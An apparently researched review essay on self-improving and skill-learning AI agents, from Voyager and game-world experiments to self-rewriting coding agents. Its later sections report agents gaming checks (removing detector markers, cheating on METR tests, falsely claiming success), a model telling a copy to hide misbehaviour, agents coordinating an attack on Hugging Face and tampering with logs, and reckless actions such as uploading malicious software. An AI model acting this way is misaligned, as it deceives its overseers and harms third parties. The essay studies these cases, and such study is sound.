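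Combining skills makes errors harder to contain. Chen and colleagues tested this by letting saved functions call each other, as Voyager's could. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 90% with separate functions to 79%, and it used more than twice as many tokens. In a dog-breed task, a basic function returned an empty field for a rare breed, which crashed the function that called it and then the function that had called that one.

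SimSkill combines several of these remedies. It adapts Voyager's loop to SUMO, a road traffic simulator, and uses separate agents to propose, attempt and judge tasks. It saves what works in Anthropic's folder format, keeps facts about the simulator in separate linked pages, and records failed attempts. A maintenance step merges and tidies the stored material.

SimSkill accumulated 150 skills and 153 pages of facts in about 80 hours. Liu and colleagues then tested it on two sets of 40 new tasks with three base models. The stored material raised success by up to 25 percentage points, but it didn't help every model and sometimes increased the cost. SimSkill is the closest counterpart to Voyager outside games. It shows that an agent's own exploration can produce useful skills when the environment gives clear feedback. A traffic simulation either runs or fails, and its outputs can expose many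 mistakes, so it is easier to check than most office tasks.

### Do stronger models need skills less?

In SkillsBench, the gain from skills had almost no correlation with success without them (about −0.03 across the 18 pairings), which suggests that stronger models don't need skills any less. GPT-5.5 had the best results without skills and still gained 16 to 20 points. The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained only 4 points, probably because it couldn't follow the instructions well enough. GLM 5.1, a mid-range model, gained the most, at nearly 26 points.

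The benefit of skills depends more clearly on the field of work. Prepared skills added 29 points in natural science but only 12 in software engineering and 10 in mathematics. Li and colleagues attribute this to training data, since models have seen far more ordinary programming than specialised work such as signal processing. A new model that has learned a procedure in training no longer needs a skill for it, but it would still need skills for a company's own rules, which no public text contains.

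SkillCraft offers some evidence that stronger models use a library better. Chen and colleagues report that models with higher success rates tended to save more through reuse, but with eight models the correlation of 0.53 could easily be due to chance. MiniMax-M2.1 had one of the highest success rates but saved only 11% of its tokens.

Which model writes a skill can matter more than which model uses it. When Chen and colleagues had four models use each other's skills on eight hard tasks, all four completed every task with Claude's skills and used 54% to 81% fewer tokens. With MiniMax's skills, the change in token use ranged from an 18% decrease to a 48% increase.

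Stronger models don't reliably write better skills, though. Averaged over the four methods in SkillLearnBench, success rates were 27% with skills from the smallest Claude model and 22% with skills from the smallest Gemini model. With skills from the middle and largest models of both families, the rates were all 31% or 32%. The newest models in these experiments are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and their successors may write better skills. For the models tested so far, a library seems most valuable when it contains knowledge the model lacks, and that knowledge has mostly had to come from people or from an environment that can show the agent its mistakes.

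## Can agents improve by training on tasks they set themselves?

Voyager kept what it learned in files and left GPT-4 unchanged. Other agents use their attempts at tasks they set themselves to train the model's weights or rewrite the code of their scaffold. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 made large gains in these ways, always in settings where a program or another model could score the results.

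### Problems that grow with the solver

The idea is older than language-model agents. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, asked whether an algorithm could invent its own problems while learning to solve them. They tested this on a simulated two-legged walker in a flat, two-dimensional world. Each stretch of terrain had its own neural network, which learned to steer the walker across it. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) breaks the algorithm into three steps:

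1. At intervals, the algorithm creates new terrains by altering those whose walkers already do well enough.
2. Each walker practises on its own terrain.
3. The algorithm tries the walkers on each other's terrains. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The algorithm keeps a new terrain only if it is neither too hard nor too easy for the existing walkers. Starting from flat ground, it produced courses with gaps, stumps and rough surfaces, together with walkers that could cross them. Walkers could not learn some of these courses from scratch, or by training on a series of terrains that led directly towards them in small steps.

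POET succeeded because it swapped walkers between terrains. A walker sometimes learned a gait on one course that later helped it succeed on another, even though the first course hadn't looked like preparation for the second. The Voyager ablation showed that a random order of tasks works badly, and POET's results suggest that even a sensible order can fail, because nobody knows in advance which tasks will be useful.

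POET could vary only a few features of the terrain. Jeff Clune, one of its creators, conceded in *AI-GAs* (2019) that the test world was too simple to produce great diversity.

### Learnable but boring

A richer world has the opposite problem, because it offers endless tasks of suitable difficulty but most of them are pointless. For example, an agent could keep learning to arrange cutlery in slightly different ways. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by measuring which tasks an agent could learn and asking a language model which of them were interesting.

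They measured learning progress by comparing two running averages of the agent's success rate on a task:

$$\text{progress} = \big|f(p_{\text{recent}}) - f(p_{\text{gradual}})\big|$$

Here $p_{\text{recent}}$ follows the success rate closely and $p_{\text{gradual}}$ follows it more slowly, so they differ when the agent's ability is changing. The function $f$ gives more weight to changes at low success rates. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, the agent also practises tasks that it is starting to forget. The language model then labels the candidate tasks based on what the agent can already do. If it labels a task boring, the chance of practising that task falls by a factor of 1,000.

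Zhang, Lehman and colleagues ran one test in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. They treated 15 of its tasks as interesting and added 90 boring ones, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood. They also added 1,023 tasks that were far too hard. The agent learned more when GPT-3 judged which tasks were interesting than when tasks were chosen at random or by learning progress alone.

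The researchers had decided beforehand which tasks were interesting, and most people could tell them from the uninteresting ones at a glance. The test therefore doesn't show whether a language model can recognise an unfamiliar task that will prove useful later. But OMNI improved on one part of Voyager's curriculum, in which GPT-4 had to guess whether a task was feasible.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) describes a successor in which the language model also writes the code for new environments, so in principle they aren't restricted to gaps and stumps as POET's were. The system compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive to check whether the new task adds anything.

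### Practice in game worlds

Google DeepMind built its screen-based agent SIMA 2 from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and fast model. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes training the agent on recordings of people playing, then with reinforcement learning on tasks that software could check. Without this training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the tasks in ten game and research environments, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%.

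The team then let the agent practise in ASKA, a Viking survival game that it had not trained on:

1. A Gemini model looks at the current situation and gives SIMA 2 a task that it can probably do from there.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and gives a score from 0 to 100. It takes off points for unnecessary actions, and a score of 50 or more counts as success.
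4. The team trains SIMA 2 on the scored attempts, and the improved agent goes back to step 1.

To test whether practice alone helped, the team first trained SIMA 2 on a fixed list of tasks, such as picking up sticks or putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 initially succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, it succeeded on all of them and scored higher on average than people with hours of experience in the game.

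The comparison with people is weaker than it sounds, because the Gemini judge that guided the training also gave the final scores. SIMA 2 could have learned a style of play that this judge scores highly. However, the team had adjusted the judge's instructions until its scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos, so its standards came partly from people.

In a second experiment, Gemini chose the tasks. The team told it to focus on skills that help a player advance, and it could see the agent's scores and assign more practice where they were low. SIMA 2 learned to use ASKA's crafting menu, for instance, which it had struggled with before. People then gave the trained agent step-by-step instructions for advancing through the game's tech tree. It built a shelter within an hour and got much further than the original version. This is better evidence of learning, because building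 a shelter is progress in the game regardless of the judge's score.

The team also tested whether the gains carried over to new places, using Genie 3, a model that generates realistic-looking worlds for a player to move through. SIMA 2 practised in cities, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and often gained 25 points or more. It also improved on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes, such as walking to a red mushroom. Nearly all of these tasks involved finding something and going to it, so the results showed transfer to new scenery but not to other kinds of activity.

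The SIMA Team suggest that an agent that trains on tasks it sets itself could go on inventing and learning new ones endlessly, but their experiments don't test this. SIMA 2 has a short memory and trouble with long tasks, and practising more short tasks may not help with either problem.

Changing the weights can also make a model worse at other tasks, a problem Voyager avoided. After its initial training on games, SIMA 2 scored 15% lower than ordinary Gemini Flash-Lite on a mathematics test and almost 20% lower on a science test. The drop would probably have been larger if the team hadn't mixed ordinary training material with the game recordings.

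### Puzzles that Python can check

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one language model both set and solve programming puzzles, with the Python programming language as the judge. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and the output that the program gives for it. The model has to work out the missing part:

| Missing part | The model's task | Python's check |
|---|---|---|
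| Output | Predict what the program returns | Compares the prediction with the real output |
| Input | Find an input that leads to the given output | Runs the program on the proposed input |
| Program | Write a program that fits some examples | Runs it on further examples that the model hasn't seen |

A round of training works as follows:

1. The model reads a few of its earlier puzzles and writes a different one.
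2. Python runs the program. The system rejects the puzzle if the program fails, uses a forbidden package or gives different outputs on two runs.
3. The model tries to solve the puzzle, and Python checks its answers.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for correct answers and for setting useful puzzles.

The reward for setting a puzzle depends on $\bar r$, the share of attempts in which the model solves it:

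$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A puzzle's reward is zero if the model always or never solves it. Otherwise the rule favours puzzles that the model rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. The reward is 0.875 for a puzzle that the model solves in one attempt out of eight, and 0.5 for one that it solves half the time.

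The only example people supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged. The "zero" in the title refers to this lack of human-supplied training puzzles, though the base models had already learned from a great deal of human text and code. The table shows average scores on standard tests before and after training, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Base model | Coding, before and after | Mathematics, before and after |
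|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B | 51.2% and 54.9% | 18.8% and 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 56.6% and 61.6% | 23.9% and 39.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14B | 60.0% and 63.6% | 20.2% and 43.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 28.5% and 31.6% | 3.4% and 6.8% |

The Qwen models improved more in mathematics than in coding, even though they had practised only on programs. Models that other researchers had trained on human-selected coding problems gained less than one point in mathematics on average. The 7B model's combined score was also 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparison model trained on human-written problems.

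But the mathematics gains may be partly due to a low starting point. After practicing on its own puzzles, the 7B coding model scored 39.1% in mathematics, only slightly more than the 37.0% that the standard instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B scored without this practice.

The smallest model seemed to stop improving after about 200 training steps, at least on tests that resembled its puzzles. The 7B and 14B models kept improving after that. Llama gained little, and a version of it trained on human-written mathematics problems did slightly better.

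An ablation on the general-purpose 7B model suggests that most of the improvement came from practising on puzzles with reliable answers, and only a small part from learning to set them. The full system raised the model's combined score from 39.8 to 46.8. The score reached 45.4 when Zhao and colleagues had the model write the puzzles but trained it only to solve them.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

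A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. In practice, such proofs are impossible for almost any useful change, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The agent's weights stay frozen, as Voyager's did, but the agent can edit its own scaffold.

The first agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. The system then repeated these steps 80 times:

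1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

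The agents decide only how to change themselves. People chose the coding tasks and the tests that define success. They also wrote the rules for running the archive, and the agents can't edit those rules.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, the best score rose from 20% to 50% in about two weeks. One agent learned to replace a single piece of text without rewriting the whole file. Another change made the agent attempt a task several times and choose the best result. When the original agent made all the modifications, progress soon slowed, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at improving agents. Progress also suffered when each new agent had to build on the latest version. Two ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their own parents, so a system that kept only the highest-scoring agent would not have produced it.

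Picking the best of many agents can overstate the gain, because some agents get lucky on the tasks used to choose them. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the winning agent scored 38.0%. It managed only 30.7% on the full set, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both. This was still a large improvement, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues checked how well it carried over:

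| Test | Starting agent | Improved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the base model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the base model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, with the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The new tools and routines helped other base models too, much as OpenKAGE's skills helped a different model in Minecraft. But all these tests involve coding, and the last gain is small. Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have produced further gains.

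In this design, a useful tool that appears on one branch of the family tree can't reach the others. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, let agents learn from each other's records. Their system chooses two parents at a time, using the score

$$\text{score} = \alpha\sqrt{\text{novelty}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the agent's success rate and novelty is high if it solves different tasks from the agents most like it. Both parents then see each other's code changes, failed attempts and test results before they modify themselves.

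The best agent from the sharing system reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for a rebuilt Darwin Gödel Machine that produced the same number of agents. Weng and colleagues traced nine important tools through both runs. The sharing system's best agent had eight of them, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent had five. The four it lacked had appeared on other branches of its run but had not spread beyond them.

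Weng and colleagues report a rise from 20.0% to 71.0%, but not all of it came from the agents' own changes. To limit costs, they started the run with Claude Haiku 4.5 and switched to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last ten rounds. They made the same switch for both methods, which makes the comparison between them fairer. A full run of either method cost about $13,000.

More recent work gives agents more freedom over how they change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its own tools while working on a problem. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points out that neither Voyager nor OMNI could rewrite the procedure it used to improve. A newer system called Hyperagents can edit that procedure.

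### What happens when the checker is wrong

Training on self-set tasks can only be as good as the judge that scores it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran into this limit when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With very long prompts, the model sometimes made up a tool call and its result instead of using the tool. In one case it reported that all the tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

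To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had the scaffold put hidden markers around real ones. If the markers turned up in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a call. One agent addressed part of the problem without cheating and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another was told not to change the markers but removed the code that added them, so the detector had nothing to find and the agent got a perfect score after only two modifications. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and this kind of cheating was more common when they left it visible.

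Even a checker that nobody tries to fool can mislead an agent when the tasks are hard. Suppose an agent really completes a share $p$ of its attempts, and the checker accepts a share $a$ of the successes and a share $b$ of the failures. The proportion of accepted attempts that are genuine is

$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

If a checker is right 95% of the time ($a=0.95$, $b=0.05$) and the agent succeeds in half of its attempts, 95% of the accepted attempts are real successes. If the agent succeeds in one attempt out of 20, only half are. At one in 100, about five out of six accepted attempts are failures, and an agent that trains on them will mostly learn mistakes. A self-set curriculum keeps moving towards tasks the agent can only just do, where these errors do the most harm.

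The checker's errors can also distort which tasks the model sets. If the same checker scored an impossible puzzle in *Absolute Zero*, the model would appear to solve it about 5% of the time. Under the reward formula, setting that puzzle would earn 0.95, close to the maximum, so the model would learn to set more puzzles like it. Voyager, by contrast, lost only a few rounds when its curriculum included a copper sword, which didn't exist in the game.

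Python avoids this because it runs the program and compares the results exactly, but this works only for puzzles with a definite answer, and Zhao and colleagues excluded programs that involve chance. Python also checks only the answer, not the reasoning behind it. During training, the Llama model once wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", and nothing in the reward discouraged that. SIMA 2's video judge can score almost anything visible on a screen, but it has no exact answer to compare with.

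### Research at the AI companies

AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones, which could become a much broader kind of self-improvement. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. The company also said it had found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration*, published that same month, that "people still set our research priorities".

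These accounts come from the companies that did the work. If they are accurate, models do a growing share of the research, but people still decide what it should aim for. This may be partly because the results of that decision are harder to check. A coding agent can rerun a benchmark to see whether a new editing tool helped, but a research team may need months of work and a lot of computing to learn whether it chose the right question.

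## Which problems of later agents appeared first in game worlds?

By the end of 2024, game agents had misjudged their own results, told each other things that weren't true and torn down a player's house for its wood. Agents outside games later did similar things with more serious consequences. Most of the early cases had an innocent explanation at the time, so they weren't clear warnings.

### Successes that had not happened

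Voyager offers little evidence of false success. Wang and colleagues describe only one error by its critic, the missed success involving spider string. The critic could also have passed a failed task, but they report no such case, and nothing in the loop would have revealed one. A wrong verdict couldn't have raised the agent's score, which was based on the items it actually obtained.

Wang and colleagues were also confident that better GPT models, and new ways of training open models, would prevent the critic's mistakes and the curriculum's copper-sword tasks.

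In 2026, the Gemini agents that killed the dragon still made false reports. Faldor and colleagues describe one case in which a program written by auratian falsely announced a success in the team's chat. Auratian withdrew the claim two minutes later and blamed "an unguarded script branch", meaning the program had posted the message without checking the result. Voyager's smelting program also ends by announcing that the work is done without checking for ingots. Voyager's critic never saw such messages, but auratian's teammates read them and could have acted on them.

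Outside games, false success has become a problem for measurement. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. On its standard scaffold, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested. For example, the model hid code in intermediate submissions to reveal information about one task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

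The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

| Cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model succeeds honestly in a share $h$ of its attempts and cheats in a share $c$. Its success rate is $h$ if cheating counts as failure, $h/(1-c)$ if testers exclude the attempts that involved cheating, and $h+c$ if cheating counts as success. With 40% honest successes and 30% cheating, the three rates are 40%, 57% and 70%. The usual rule, counting cheating as failure, may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. But excluding those attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the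 estimate.

METR considers none of the three numbers reliable. It concluded from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

Auratian's false report came from a programming mistake, which the agent corrected, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating targeted the test itself. Readers of the Voyager paper could have predicted that agents' claims would need an outside check, but not that agents would try to defeat it. Wang and colleagues' rule against searching far through rock dealt with an exploit of the game, not of the critic. A much closer precedent for Sol's cheating was the coding agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments that removed the markers its detector relied on.

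The researchers found no cheating by the Gemini team in the logs they sampled by hand. The team's instructions prohibited exploiting flaws in the game or its scoring. Its goal was also hard to fake because the server itself recorded the dragon's death, a kind of record that most office and research tasks lack.

### Errors that travel between agents

*Project Sid* gives the clearest early warning that errors can build up across a group of agents. Altera's diagram shows errors accumulating over successive calls to a language model, within one agent, and across a group. The paper adds that even a small rate of hallucination can "poison" an agent's later behaviour.

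Some arithmetic supports the concern. If each call goes wrong with probability $e$, the chance of at least one error in $n$ calls is

$$1-(1-e)^n$$

In the experiment on village roles, each agent generated a new subgoal every 5 to 10 seconds for 20 minutes, or 120 to 240 subgoals. If each subgoal had a 1% chance of error, an agent would have a 70% to 91% chance of making at least one mistake, and the village of 30 would make 36 to 72 on average. Mistakes are practically certain in a group of that size, so the important question is whether the agents correct them before passing them on.

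Altera did not track a false belief from one agent to the next in any of its experiments. The agent with the imaginary bagel and the one who promised a pickaxe are only illustrations. The tax votes and the spread of Pastafarianism show that a few agents could change what many others said or did, so errors could presumably spread the same way. But news of the Smallville party spread without any agent making it up, so information can also pass through a group intact.

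The Gemini team is a more recent case, with better models. Besides auratian's false success, Faldor and colleagues describe how janesick burned to death and one second later reported coming back with twelve portions of blaze powder. The timing suggests that a program sent this message too. Gyldenia pointed out the contradiction within three minutes, before the team could base any plans on the report.

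Faldor and colleagues chose these two examples to illustrate good teamwork, and they don't report how many errors went uncaught. The conditions also made errors easier to correct, because the team had only four players with instructions to verify results and report honestly, and a program could check most claims against the game.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol points to a problem that *Project Sid* did not anticipate. OpenAI shared incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. Altera's remedy, keeping each agent's words consistent with its actions, doesn't help if the agent's plan is to hide misbehaviour.

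### Doing what the instruction said

The most vivid stories about goals come from players who let Claude 3.5 Sonnet onto Minecraft servers in late 2024, but these are anecdotes without logs or repeated runs. Micael's *AI trying to play Minecraft* reposts one by the X user repligate, who had connected the model to a server through MINDcraft.

According to repligate, Sonnet treated a request for some gold as an instruction to get as much as possible. It kept a diary of what had failed, changed its methods, and left holes across the landscape that players fell into. When it carried materials to the group's house, it went in and out by smashing the windows instead of using the door. Asked to protect the players, it teleported from one to another every few seconds and killed any monsters nearby. When told to protect repligate in particular, it also tried to build a wall around the player and kept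 adjusting it as repligate ran away.

Repligate called this the closest thing to "Bostrom-style catastrophic AI misalignment" they had seen in practice. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described machines that do great harm by pursuing a simple goal without limit.

The newsletter *AI #87* reported a similar case second-hand in October 2024. Sonnet was building a treehouse and issued a command to collect 15 jungle logs. The command didn't distinguish trees from buildings, so Sonnet took apart someone's house until the owner told it to stop.

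These incidents probably have different causes. The treehouse story mainly shows that the command was crude, since a careful person using it might also have demolished the house. Route-finding software may likewise have chosen the windows, because glass breaks quickly. The wall is harder to blame on the tools. According to repligate, Sonnet wrote the code for it, and the code did keep monsters away from the player. But it didn't account for the player still wanting to move, which nobody had thought to mention.

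*Detecting AI Agent Failure Modes in Simulations* describes another agent, which strayed from its assigned task. For a hackathon, Michael Andrzejewski gave the agent control of a Minecraft area measuring 100 by 100 by 320 blocks and told it to fill the area with diamond without affecting anything outside. One command could fill at most 32,768 blocks, so the job needed at least 98 commands. The agent began with diamond blocks, placed diamond ore on about the 14th action, and had moved on to gold ore by the 22nd. Over the next 20 actions it drifted towards building a castle from gold, glass and other materials.

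Andrzejewski calls this goal drift. It happened even though the goal stayed at the top of the agent's prompt throughout. The prompt also contained the agent's last ten actions, and he suspects that one unusual choice made the next one more likely, but he didn't test this. The early drift is debatable, since ore yields diamonds and the prompt asked for diamonds "in every way possible", but gold is clearly a departure from the goal.

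His remedy was a second model with no memory of the run, which occasionally checked the agent's actions and reminded it of the goal. The agent had failed in all five early runs and succeeded in all five later ones. But the runs were few and the prompt had also changed, so we can't be sure how much the second model contributed. At first, neither model noticed that some commands affected creatures outside the permitted area.

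Anthropic later found a serious version of single-minded behaviour outside games when it investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its models. It identified "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. In the case that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software is installed.

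In this case, as with the wall, an agent took an instruction literally, but here it should have known that other people would object. Uploading malicious software to a public collection is obviously objectionable, whereas Sonnet had to guess a preference that nobody had stated in Minecraft.

### What the games hid

Wang and colleagues described Minecraft as a "safe and harmless" environment and said that using Voyager on physical robots would require added safety constraints. The precaution was sensible, but they associated danger with machines that move. An agent that writes and runs programs can do damage without a robot if its computer is connected to other people's.

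In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a several-day attack that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating it.

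Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on their whole test, and they then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, including by attempting to tamper with logs. According to other METR figures in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the scorer worked.

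In July 2026, the agents' messages helped them work together on something they should not have been doing. Project Sid had also involved a thousand agents, but it gave little reason to expect this. Altera had worried that false information would make groups less effective.

The problem of unreliable records was also hard to see in Minecraft. Faldor and colleagues recommend studying teams of agents "in a setting where every step is visible". They could largely trust the record of their own run, because the players' programs could not write files or start other processes. The Hugging Face investigators, by contrast, had to deal with both the attempts to tamper with logs and fake transcripts, which noze puts at 7% of the transcripts examined.

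The most basic difference is that a Minecraft agent is right to believe it is in a game, so no Minecraft experiment could have revealed the second recurring fault that Anthropic's investigation found in Claude. Besides acting recklessly, Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

### Warning or hindsight

The best argument for using games as an early warning is that they make faults easy to find and study with little harm. Andrzejewski saw an agent exceed its boundary, changed the set-up and tried again, and the worst damage was a crashed game. In response to the treehouse incident, Seth Lazar suggested using separate verifiers, or agents that can recognise morally relevant features of a new situation, according to *AI #87*. His proposal would apply equally well outside Minecraft. *AI #87* agreed that this was probably necessary but thought it raised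 further questions.

However, anyone looking back from 2026 can pick the game incidents that match later problems and forget the rest. Voyager tried to burn cobblestone, Project Sid's agents got stuck crafting oak logs, and Smallville's residents agreed to almost anything. On repligate's server, Claude Opus was a "harmless goofball" that got carried away with chat and often forgot to do anything in the game. An observer in 2024 could point to one model that pursued its goal too hard, another that barely pursued it, and a third agent that wandered from diamonds to castles. These faults suggest different precautions, and nothing in the games showed which would matter most in later models.

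One of the investigators of the July attack wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it had surprised her, and called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Her surprise suggests that knowing agents might exploit a scorer was not enough to predict that hundreds of them would attack a company to do it. It doesn't prove that game experiments were useless, since they could still have shown that agents exploit scorers.

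Other evidence was often closer to the later problems than evidence from game-world agents. Anthropic had already described milder forms of recklessness and biased reasoning in the reports it publishes with its models. Those reports covered the same family of models that caused Anthropic's incidents, whereas Voyager ran on GPT-4.

Good behaviour in a game is even weaker evidence. METR found it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. METR had already seen the model reason at length about the test environment. A model that can do that can also recognise Minecraft, and might behave differently there than elsewhere.

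Anthropic's incidents complicate this argument. If a model mistakes a real network for a test, its behaviour in tests becomes a better guide to what it will do on that network. Games could then show how it treats things it believes don't matter. The games would still need a scorer the agent could access and something worth protecting that the instructions don't mention, such as a neighbour's house. Voyager's experiments had neither, and the players who saw Claude break windows found the problem by accident.
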